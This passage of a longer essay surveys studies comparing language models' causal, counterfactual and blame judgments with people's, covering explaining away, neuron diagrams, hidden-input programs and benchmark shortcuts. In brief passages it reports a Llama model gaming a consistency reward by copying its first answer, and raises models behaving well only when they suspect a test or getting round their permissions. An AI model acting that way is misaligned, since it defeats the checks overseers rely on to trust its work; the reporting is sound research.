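Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided some of this problem by inventing a hobby called glubbing. They gave the model a hundred people's weekly hours of glubbing, averaging about 45, with a grade for each. In some versions more glubbing earned better grades, and in others less did. The model reported the average accurately, but its first number shifted towards the hours with better grades. They also found that the model's values across their categories did not match people's. If both results hold up, GPT-4 tended to produce good possibilities first, as people do, but differed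 from people on which possibilities are good.

Nie and colleagues tested causal judgment in 2023, using 144 stories from the psychological literature. In one, Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy climbs on although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. People tend to say Billy caused it to break. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no, and Nie and colleagues counted the verdict as ambiguous when the answers split almost evenly.

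GPT-4 matched the human verdict on 43.1% of the stories, the best result of any model. Answering "no" every time would have matched on about 35%. Some of the disagreement came from the ambiguous stories, where a model had to recognise that people were divided. But even on the clear stories, GPT-4 was only modestly better than chance at distinguishing those where people said "yes" from those where they said "no".

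Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the low scores are poor evidence about current ones. Larger models generally agreed better with people overall. The more interesting result is that the models still differed quite a lot from people in how much weight they gave to individual factors, such as whether somebody had broken a norm or had merely failed to act. Two reasoners who weight factors differently can agree about most ordinary stories and still disagree about a new case in which the factors favor different answers.

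## People and language models given the same causal problems

Some causal problems reveal what a person or a language model assumes about things nobody has mentioned. Suppose a burglar alarm rings and its owner suspects a burglary. The owner then hears about an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so a burglary now seems less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away. How much less likely the burglary becomes depends on what else might set off the alarm, such as a cat or a loose wire, and the owner has to guess at those other causes.

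In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Hanna Dettki, Charley Wu and Bob Rehder gave problems of this kind to more than 20 language models and compared their answers with those of 48 students. Most of the models explained away more strongly than the students did, and they gave less weight to causes the problems didn't mention.

### Eleven questions without correct answers

The students' answers come from an experiment that Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017. The students read about two causes of one effect, in a story about society, the weather or the economy. In the society story, high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer opportunities. Low interest in religion also causes high mobility in the story, because people without religious restraint give in to greed and pile up wealth. This section uses "urban" for societies with high urbanisation,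 "secular" for those with low interest in religion, and "mobile" for those with high mobility.

Rehder and Waldmann chose topics that the students were unlikely to know much about. They also reversed some of the variables, so that some students read that high urbanisation causes low mobility. They did both to make the students rely on the story.

The students answered eleven questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Three were about how likely the effect was when neither, one or both of the causes were present. Two were about how likely one cause was, given only that the other was present or absent. The other six were about how likely a cause was, given information about the effect, such as how likely a mobile society is to be urban if it is also secular. The students weren't told how common each cause was or how reliably it produced the effect, so they had to make assumptions about both, and no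 question had a single correct answer.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder gave the models the story and each question as a single text. They either asked for a number straight away or told the model to think step by step first. In some versions they replaced the meaningful words with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In others they added irrelevant text, either "Lorem ipsum" filler or a sentence from one of the other stories. These variations combined to make eight conditions. The students saw only the original version, so nobody knows how much nonsense words or distractions would have affected them.

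### What the size of the drop reveals

Dettki, Wu and Rehder described each set of answers with a formula known as a noisy-OR. Let b, the background, be the probability that the effect occurs when neither of the stated causes is present. Let m₁ and m₂ be the strengths of the two causes, meaning the probability that each produces the effect by itself when it is present. The effect fails to occur only if everything that could produce it fails, so

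P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

Suppose that half of all societies are urban and half are secular, that the background is 0.1 and that both strengths are 0.8. A society that is urban but not secular is mobile with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. One that is neither is mobile with probability 0.1, and one that is both with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964. Someone who learns that a society is mobile can now work out how likely it is to be urban:

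- if it is not secular, 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89
- if it is secular, 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

The probability that the society is urban is 0.35 lower if we learn that it is secular than if we learn that it is not. The size of this drop depends on the assumptions.

| | Background 0, strengths 1 | Background 0.1, strengths 0.8 | Background 0.4, strengths 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, if neither urban nor secular | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
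| Mobile, if urban only | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Mobile, if both | 1 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Urban, if mobile and not secular | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Urban, if mobile and secular | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Drop | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Strength minus background | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The students' drop was about 0.1, close to the last column. The three columns are nearly the same for a mobile society that is secular, but they differ for one that is not secular, where being urban is the only possible cause of mobility in the story. Someone who reasons as in the first column concludes that this society must be urban, while someone who reasons as in the last column thinks something else may well have made it mobile.

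The table shows that weak explaining away can follow from a reasonable assumption, although psychologists usually count it as a bias. Dettki, Wu and Rehder used the measure in the bottom row to tell such assumptions apart. The measure is close to 1 for someone who treats the story as a complete set of rules, and lower for someone who allows for factors the story doesn't mention.

The formula cannot account for another habit of the students. When they knew nothing about mobility, they thought a society was more likely to be urban if it was secular. In a noisy-OR with causes that occur independently, that probability stays the same whatever the background and strengths are. People make the same error in many other experiments, and seem to expect causes of the same effect to occur together. The students may have guessed that real cities are less religious, since the story said only that each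 cause could produce the effect independently, not that the causes were unrelated. But reversing the variables should have cancelled out such guesses, and Rehder and Waldmann found that the reversals made no significant difference.

### How the models answered

Like the students, the models judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present. In *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Dettki (2025) reports that the correlation between each model's answers and the students' ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 when the models answered directly, and from 0.69 to 0.86 when they reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.34 to 0.85. Stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were already at about 0.85 and gained little. Dettki attributes this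 ceiling to the students' answers, which varied too much for any model to match them more closely.

These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the answers. If people answer 64 and 55 and a model answers 100 and 50, the correlation is perfect, although the model's drop is more than five times as large. A model can therefore correlate highly with people even if its answers reflect very different assumptions about unmentioned causes.

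In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), Dettki found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students. (This counts different settings of the same GPT-5 model as separate models.) Only eight showed a false dependence between the causes when they answered directly. On the measure in the table's bottom row, most models scored above the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1.

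The exceptions were mostly small or old models. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not explain away at all when they answered directly. A few models gave more weight to unmentioned causes than the students did. Step-by-step reasoning usually brought the exceptions closer to the other models, but it did not always help. For example, it slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini and made the false dependence worse in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

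Replacing the words with nonsense made little difference to most of the stronger models, which suggests that they were not just recalling facts about cities and religion. Adding irrelevant text did more harm, weakening explaining away in many models and making false dependence more common, though still less common than in people. Step-by-step reasoning reversed much of this effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly the same way under all eight conditions.

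The students answered consistently, so carelessness alone does not explain their answers. Dettki measured consistency by fitting the noisy-OR to ten of the questions and using it to predict the answer to the eleventh, repeating this for each question. The predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the students' answers, 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it answered directly. The best models were also consistent, but they made different assumptions from the students.

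An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), tested four older models on the same problems. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro failed to explain away. Even when told that the society was mobile, they judged it more likely to be urban if it was secular. They also treated the independent causes as related more than people did. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. The more capable models ranked their answers more as people did, but lacked the associative habit that people and the weaker models share.

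### Why people's answers are less extreme

Dettki, Wu and Rehder suggest that people allow for things the story doesn't mention, whereas most of the models treat the story as complete. Two other explanations could account for at least part of the difference.

The students moved a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number, so the slider may have pulled the students' answers towards the middle. Their average answers spanned 66 points, whereas a background of 0.1 and strengths of 0.8 would give answers from 10 to 96, a span of 86. If the slider had shrunk every difference in the same proportion, it would have reduced a drop of 0.35 to about 0.27. The students' drop was much smaller than that, so the slider is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

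The other explanation is a mental shortcut. In a psychological model called the mutation sampler, a person first imagines a simple case, in which everything is present or everything is absent, then moves to other possible cases and bases their answer on the few they have imagined. After only a few steps, most of these cases still resemble the starting point, so the causes seem to go together. This produces both false dependence and weak explaining away. Dettki and colleagues found that the model described the students' answers slightly better than an ordinary causal model did, with an average of about four imagined cases.

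The two accounts lead to different expectations about advanced AI. A system with plenty of computing power could imagine thousands of cases, which would remove the errors that come from imagining only a few. But computing power does not determine how much to allow for causes the story leaves out. The false dependence suggests that people take a shortcut, since unmentioned causes of mobility would not produce it. People may also be allowing for unmentioned causes, but eleven probability judgments are too few to show how much each factor contributes to their answers.

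### What a strict reader does with a hypothetical

The juror who inferred a conspiracy from the remark in court had, in effect, assumed there was almost no chance that an unmentioned cause explained it. A reasoner that treats a description as complete is especially likely to make this mistake when a hypothetical removes the usual explanation.

Unmentioned causes matter just as much under Pearl's procedure. Take a society that is mobile and urban but not secular, and ask whether it would still have been mobile if it had not been urban. Assume that the unmentioned causes work separately from urbanisation and would have stayed as they were. The answer is then the probability that they had already done enough to make the society mobile, which is b divided by the probability that an urban, non-secular society is mobile:

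- with background 0 and strengths 1, 0 / 1 = 0
- with background 0.1 and strengths 0.8, 0.1 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12
- with background 0.4 and strengths 0.5, 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

So two readers can disagree without contradicting anything in the story, one saying that the society would certainly not have been mobile and the other that it probably would have been. If a planning agency paid an AI for whatever mobility its new cities had added, the cities would get all the credit under the strict reading, but less than half under the reading closest to the students' answers.

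In the experiment, people and models had to suppose they had observed one thing and judge how likely another was. This tests conditioning, not counterfactual reasoning. A model may handle conditioning strictly but still allow for unmentioned causes when it imagines a change to the past. The models also gave their own judgments and did not have to predict the students' answers, so the results don't show whether they can forecast human judgments.

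Different instructions might also change the pattern. The prompts did not say whether to ignore unmentioned causes or allow for them, and Dettki, Wu and Rehder think this could partly explain the gap. The models may have treated the story as a logic puzzle, where it is sensible to assume that the stated rules are complete. If one extra sentence about other possible causes would make their answers resemble people's, designers could easily fix the difference wherever they know they need that sentence. This would be harder to do for a goal that refers to an unfamiliar hypothetical. The newest models in the comparison date from August 2025, and later ones might interpret such a story differently.

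Models that follow stated rules strictly are not necessarily good at causal reasoning in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* tested whether models recognise when a supposed cause makes no difference. The researchers expected models to find this easy, because a computer can do the sums exactly, but the models answered unreliably. The researchers took this as support for the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it.

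### Diagrams with nothing left out

Models have come closer to human judgments on problems that are fully stated. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) used neuron diagrams, which Lewis popularised. Each circle represents an event that either happens or doesn't, and lines show which events trigger or block others.

One such diagram fits a story in which a woman poisons a man's coffee, and he drinks it and dies. If she had not poisoned it, her accomplice would have. In the diagram, her decision (C) triggers her poison (D), which triggers the death (E). The accomplice's readiness (A) would trigger the accomplice's poison (B), which would also trigger E, but C blocks B.

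People say that C caused the death and A did not. The simple test of whether the effect would have occurred without the cause gives the wrong answer here, because without C, B would not have been blocked and the death would still have happened. Vervoort and Nikolaev propose a definition that fits people's verdict. In a case like this, it removes C but keeps B blocked, as B actually was, and the death does not happen. A reasoner who agrees with people about the cause seems to hold fixed something that would have changed without C.

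Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 diagrams in words and asked models what had caused the last event. GPT-3.5 found the right causes in one diagram and GPT-4 in 13. In February 2025, they asked newer models for short answers that named only the earliest causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was fully right on 14 diagrams and partly right on 9, and DeepSeek-R1 was fully right on 10 and partly right on the other 15. OpenAI's o3-mini was fully right on only 2. The request for short answers, which GPT-4 had not received, may have lowered o3-mini's score. All the models did worse on the most complicated diagrams.

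These scores measure agreement with philosophers more than with people in general. For the diagrams in a standard book on causation, the "correct" answers are those its two authors considered intuitive. For the rest, Vervoort and Nikolaev used their own judgment, and they built their definition to match both sets of answers. They suspect most people would find it hard to score as well as the models, but they did not test anyone.

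The researchers also gave Gemini a small test with explicit suppositions. After it had named the causes in nine of the diagrams, they asked what would happen if an outside intervention prevented or produced one of the events, and how a further intervention could change the result. Gemini answered 20 of the 25 questions correctly, including those about causes. When it was right, it usually kept everything before the intervention unchanged, as people do by default.

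Gemini made one of its mistakes on the diagram that fits the poisoning. Vervoort and Nikolaev asked what would happen if an intervention prevented D. The poisoner's decision, C, has still happened and still blocks B, so E, the death, should not occur. Gemini said that E would still occur because A would lead to B. That would be right only if C had not happened either. A back-tracking reasoner would give this kind of answer, though Gemini may just have failed to account for C blocking B.

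The good scores are consistent with the results about cities and religion. The description of a neuron diagram lists every event and connection, so a strict reader can treat it as complete without error. A problem of this kind tests whether a model holds the right things fixed among the events described. A safety scheme that refers to a hypothetical world also depends on everything the description omits.

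### Judging people by what they could have done

Judgments of blame involve counterfactuals more directly, because people consider what somebody could have done. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 using a made-up game show where two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the box rises if their combined force at least equals its weight.

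In one example, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. One makes 20% effort and exerts a force of 1, while the other makes 60% effort and exerts a force of 3, so they fail to lift it. If the other's effort stayed the same, the lazier contestant would have needed to make at least 40% effort for the pair to succeed, and the harder worker at least 80%. If every level of effort above the actual one is equally likely, the pair would have succeeded about three times out of four when the lazier contestant tried harder, and about half the time when the harder worker did. By this calculation, the lazier contestant deserves more blame.

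People's ratings closely followed a formula that averages how hard each contestant tried with how easily either could have changed the outcome by trying more or less hard. The correlation was 0.92 for blame after a failure and 0.90 for credit after a success. The models' ratings mostly followed force, meaning how much each contestant had contributed.

The difference appears when contestants differ in strength. If contestants with strengths of 8 and 4 both make half their maximum effort, they exert forces of 4 and 2. People blame them about equally for a failure, while the models blame the weaker one more. If the two exert the same force, people blame the stronger one, who tried less hard, while the models blame both about equally.

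GPT-4's ratings of credit still had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, because contestants who try harder usually also exert more force. Its ratings of blame had a correlation of only 0.46. As with the rank correlations in the problems about mobility, the high correlation for credit did not mean that GPT-4 judged on the same basis as people. The difference would matter to anyone who let a model decide how to share a bonus, because when Xiang and colleagues asked for bonuses instead of blame or credit, people rewarded effort and the models again mainly rewarded force.

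Xiang and colleagues consider several reasons why the models' ratings differ from people's. The models may be unable to work out the counterfactuals, or may not treat them as relevant to responsibility. People also have a practical reason to care about effort, because it shows who will be a good partner next time. Somebody who cares only about whether the box is lifted has less reason to consider anything but force. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling the models that the contestants will work together again, which might make their ratings more like people's. They tested only 2024 versions of GPT models.

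## Tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models

Answering a counterfactual question means first deciding what else the supposition changes, and then working out what follows. In the experiment on cities and religion, the best models differed from the students mainly at the first step. Most tests of counterfactual reasoning are designed to measure the second. A model can lose marks at either step, and a single score doesn't show which, so it helps to know where each test's "correct" answers come from.

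### Programs with a hidden input

Many questions worded as counterfactuals don't require abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. If a question states every relevant fact, a model can change one and recalculate. In one earlier test, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100. The task is unfamiliar, but the model doesn't have to infer any hidden facts.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, made abduction unavoidable by writing short computer programs with an input that the model cannot see. One of their programs takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. It then follows these rules:

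- if x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r
- if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x
- if x is 15 or less, return r − x

Suppose somebody ran the program with x = 20 and got 120. What would it have returned with x = 2? With x = 20, the seven possible values of r give 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 and 160, so r must have been 6. Keeping r at 6 and changing x to 2 gives 6 − 2 = 4. Someone who skipped the abduction and ran the program again with x = 2 could get anything from 0 to 6. Someone who already knew that r was 6 could ignore the first run, which would make the question interventional.

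Some of the programs return only a remainder, so several hidden values fit the same output. If this one returned the remainder after dividing its result by 7, an output of 1 for x = 20 would mean that r was 2 or 6. The full answer for x = 2 would then be "0 or 4", and a model that answered only "4" would not count as exactly right.

| Percentage of answers exactly right | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
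|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden number, simple branches | 25.6 | 60.6 | 76.2 |
| One hidden number, longer branches | 32.9 | 59.0 | 90.2 |
| One hidden number, loops | 4.4 | 46.9 | 74.4 |
| Three hidden numbers | 41.7 | 58.8 | 42.3 |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini are nearly perfect when they are given the hidden numbers in a program and score less than half when they aren't. Their detailed results support this only for programs with three hidden numbers. With one hidden number, o4-mini scored far above half even without being given it. Models that don't reason at length before answering did worst on programs with loops, mostly scoring below 10%, although some scored above 70% when given the hidden number.

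One of the printed loop questions shows why. The program runs its loop x times, adding to two running totals. It returned 36 for x = 10. To find r, a solver has to guess a value, work through ten rounds of addition, and adjust the guess. Only r = 9 produces 36, and with that value the program returns 23 for x = 8. The interventional version needs a single pass through the loop.

The question requires everything else to stay unchanged, which leaves little room for a different view of what to hold fixed. The programs with three hidden numbers are a possible exception. Many combinations might produce the same output, and the printed example includes no limit on the size of the numbers, so a model could reason properly and still list a different set of answers from the key.

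The same paper has a set of word problems. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost? The discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fees were $3, or 50 cents a tray, and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o answered 93.1% of such problems correctly when the problem stated the fee and 68.6% when it didn't. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. The answer also depends on a convention, since a real caterer might offer a bigger discount on 11 trays than on 6. People who have done sums at school know that "all else unchanged" means they should ignore that possibility.

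### What training changed

A typical mistake in the models' written reasoning was to assume an arbitrary value for the hidden number because the problem looked too complicated, which is a failure of abduction. Models also sometimes split the problem into needless cases or tried every possible hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues count trying every value as poor planning, which seems harsh when there are only seven. Their planning scores therefore partly measure how closely a model follows Pearl's order of steps. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not score higher on planning. The 7B model (7 billion parameters) outscored the 32B model on planning in three of the four kinds of program.

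The researchers then trained the smaller Qwen models in two ways, using only programs with simple branches. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward whenever its final answer was exactly right. On programs with simple branches, the 7B model's share of exactly right answers rose from 13.9% to 59.0% with fine-tuning and to 67.8% with reinforcement learning. On programs with three hidden numbers, it rose from 17.9% to 23.3% with fine-tuning and to 36.3% with reinforcement learning. On loops, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1% with fine-tuning and rose only to 8.1% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also improved answers to word problems, which neither method had trained on, while fine-tuning did not.

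So models can learn to work out what follows from a supposition, and some of the skill transfers. But the reward depends on running the program with the other input to get the output, and nobody can do the same for a person's idealised reflection.

### Suppositions that contradict what a model knows

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives an example of a question that requires a model to set aside one stored fact and keep another: where would the Eiffel Tower be if Paris were in Italy? The answer counted as correct is Italy, which assumes that the tower would still be in Paris. That is sensible if the border had run differently, but if Paris had always been an Italian city, a French engineer might have built his tower somewhere else. Most people don't consider this second possibility, and the "correct" answer depends on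 their not considering it.

In the main experiment, the model had to assume that one event causes another, then answer a yes-or-no question about a further effect. GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with extended reasoning) scored between 90% and 100% when the assumption agreed with common knowledge. When the assumption added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, they scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples hardly improved its score in the contradictory case. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) also attributes such drops mainly to the conflict with stored knowledge.

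One of the contradictory questions states that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The correct answer, according to the key, is yes, because deserts have cacti. But the prompt doesn't specify whether rain still has its other usual effects, such as flooding the ground where cacti grow. It asks whether one event "logically" causes the other, and one version invites the model to extrapolate beyond what it has been told. A model that answers no may have failed to accept the supposition, or it may have used more real-world knowledge than the key allows. Yamin and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so it isn't clear how many would have agreed with the key.

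They avoided this ambiguity by training very small models from scratch on invented facts, with an exact rule for which fact a supposition replaces. Models that first met suppositions late in training learned shortcuts, such as repeating whatever the supposition mentioned, and never did well when the supposition was irrelevant. Models that had seen suppositions from the start scored close to 100% on every kind of question. This suggests that the problem lies in when and how models learn to handle suppositions, rather than in what such networks can learn.

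### Policies with surprising effects

Published experiments can also supply the correct answers for these tests. For example, when some daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness increased. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 such findings from economics and social science. He asked four models about each finding ten times in each of five prompt styles, which produced 8,000 answers. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

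The paper mainly claims that intuition interferes with the model's reasoning, but the accuracy scores alone don't show this. On the harder questions, where the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, it scored 68.2% on findings most people would expect and 69% on findings that contradict common expectations. Step-by-step reasoning did help more on the expected findings, raising accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, compared with 13.8 on the surprising ones. Even that result depends on labels on which three annotators only partly agreed, with an agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

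The daycare question was among the hardest, with 39% of answers correct. Someone who predicts that a fine will reduce lateness assumes that it changes the price of being late but not the parents' attitudes. According to the usual explanation, their attitudes did change, because they had felt obliged to arrive on time and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. The likely mistake is therefore in the initial assumption, and careful calculation afterwards would not correct it.

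The right answer here is a matter of fact, not human convention, because the centres really did introduce the fine. (Some other findings are less secure. Researchers still dispute whether concealed-carry laws increase violent crime, the question the models answered worst.) In this study, a finding is counter-intuitive if ordinary people expect the opposite, so a model that gets it wrong is judging the case as most people would. Designers who want an AI to fill in a hypothetical world "as we would" need to decide whether that includes our mistakes about fines. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the harder surprising questions right, so designers who wanted those mistakes would have to ask for them explicitly.

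The models may have recalled some of the correct answers from their training data, which probably included these findings because the study used only well-known ones. Accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a finding, which is evidence against recall, but 40 cases are too few to rule it out.

### Changing a question and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency, which, unlike the tests described so far, needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes something in it and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match. For example, 5 boxes of 4 pencils hold 20 pencils. If one box were empty, there would be 16. If that box were full after all, there would be 20 again.

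Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small models from the Llama 3, Phi and Qwen3 families. On school mathematics problems, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised some of the answers. On questions about short programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were right. In several inconsistent answers that Lin and colleagues examined, the model had failed to reverse its own change. In one, it only restated the change.

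Discarding inconsistent answers and retrying, which took about four attempts on average, improved several models' scores on altered versions of the school problems. Only the Llama models benefited on altered programs.

A model can pass the check even if its middle answer is wrong, because nothing compares that answer with the truth. A model that answered 20, then 3, then 20 would pass. The model also writes all three answers in one text, so it can copy the first answer as the last. After too many rounds of training with consistency as the reward, a Llama model learned to make the last answer match the first. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early, or asking the three questions separately where this matters.

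The check also can't detect when two reasoners hold different things fixed. In one of the paper's examples, a logical counterfactual, the reader has to suppose that 6 is a prime number and then say whether 6 is divisible by 2. Someone who keeps the arithmetic and changes the meaning of "prime" will say yes, while someone who keeps the meaning and changes the arithmetic will say no. Both will say yes again once the supposition is withdrawn, and both will get full marks, so the check gives no reason to prefer either answer.

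### Open questions and alternate history

Most "what if" questions people ask have no single answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 of them from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and the cartoonist Randall Munroe's *What If*, and had six models write a short essay on each. Another model, GPT-5.4, gave every essay two marks. It based the first on breaking the essay into claims and checking whether the text clearly stated each causal link between them, and the second on criteria written for that question. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55.

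Among the essays that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a causal gap, meaning a consequence given with no account of how it would come about. Between 30% and 39% of each model's weak essays also drifted away from the supposition, except for GPT-5.5, at 14.5%. Drifting is a failure to carry the supposition through, whatever one thinks the essay should have held fixed. A causal gap is harder to interpret, because the model might have been able to supply the missing step but left it out.

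The grading criteria reflect choices about what to hold fixed. One question is what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. The first criterion requires a believable "point of divergence", an earlier change in American society that would have made the policy possible. An essay that relies on a sudden change of policy gets the lowest marks. In the worked example, a model took the policy as given and predicted a modest military effect and a much larger effect on women's position after the war. The judge gave the answer 3 out of 10 on this criterion.

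The essay kept the past fixed, as Lewis's priorities and Pearl's intervention both recommend. The criterion rewards back-tracking, which writers of alternate history usually use because much of the interest is in how the world could have got there. Neither approach is a mistake, but a model loses marks if it keeps the past fixed, as people do by default in everyday conversation. The final score doesn't separate these lost marks from those lost for bad reasoning.

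Human graders largely agreed with the automatic ones. Their final scores correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between two humans. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge produced the same ranking of the six models, so it is unlikely that GPT-5.5 came first because a related model graded it, though this doesn't show whether the criteria are the right ones.

### Would a different prompt have changed the answer?

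A counterfactual about how a language model would answer a different prompt can be checked by running that prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a small function, randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

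Experiments like this produce questions whose answers are known. A predictor reads the original conversation and a claim that some edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it shifted the rate by no more than 15, and they exclude claims where the shift fell in between.

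Claude Opus 4.8 made most of the predictions. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never a causal link between them.

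Researchers trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on the results of experiments on their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting that behaviour, including in conversations from a source not used in training, and ended up about as good at it as Opus 4.8, which predicted them from outside. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the gains don't seem to come from looking inward.

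The correct answer in these tests depends little on convention, because the edited prompt specifies what changes and running it shows what happens. Strictly, though, the questions are interventional rather than counterfactual. They concern how often a behaviour occurs in a fresh set of replies, not what a particular reply would have been if the prompt had changed and the random choices had stayed the same. Answering them therefore doesn't require inferring anything hidden about the original run.

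The cases that matter more for safety have no such clean test. Finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test would require an edit that removes only that suspicion, and there may be no such edit. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that statements about what a model believed often imply an unstated counterfactual. For example, the claim that a model thought it legitimate to get round its permissions is reassuring only if the model would have respected them had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

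### What a higher score would mean

Scores on formal tests have risen quickly, but some of the rise may have nothing to do with reasoning. CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, uses templates to generate questions about causal diagrams and probabilities. Recent reasoning models often score above 90% on it. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that a random forest, a simple statistical method that does not model causes, reached 87% using superficial features of the text. One type of question can nearly always be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

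Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of the causal structure, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers think it more likely that the models had seen CLadder's templates in training than that they filled in the missing structure as the designers would have. The second explanation would be better for a safety scheme, because a habit learned from templates is not much use elsewhere. After training on 16,000 examples, four open models rose from between 52% and 64% accuracy to above 94%.

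Clarke and colleagues found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test with different templates. Wang and colleagues report CounterBench scores between 77% and 86% for the six models they tested. The prompts may explain much of the gap, since Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. Scores evidently depend on the prompt as well as the model. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Clarke and colleagues tested on CLadder, and developers have released newer models since. Low scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence that current models would fail.

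Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, warn against reading too much into success on simple questions with one altered fact, because real cases involve long contexts, several interacting events and unobserved factors. Harder tests can address this concern. If later models answered nearly every question correctly on harder tests without such shortcuts, that would be good evidence that they can predict what people will say about ordinary suppositions, because many of the answer keys record what people take for granted, such as that a caterer's discount won't change or that a tower stays with its city.

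It is harder to see how a test could cover suppositions that no person has made, because its answer key has to come from a program somebody can run, an experiment somebody has done, or a judgment somebody has written down. Two AIs could disagree about whether the backup in QACI changes along with the file and still both score perfectly on the programs with hidden inputs, because each of those questions specifies what stays the same.
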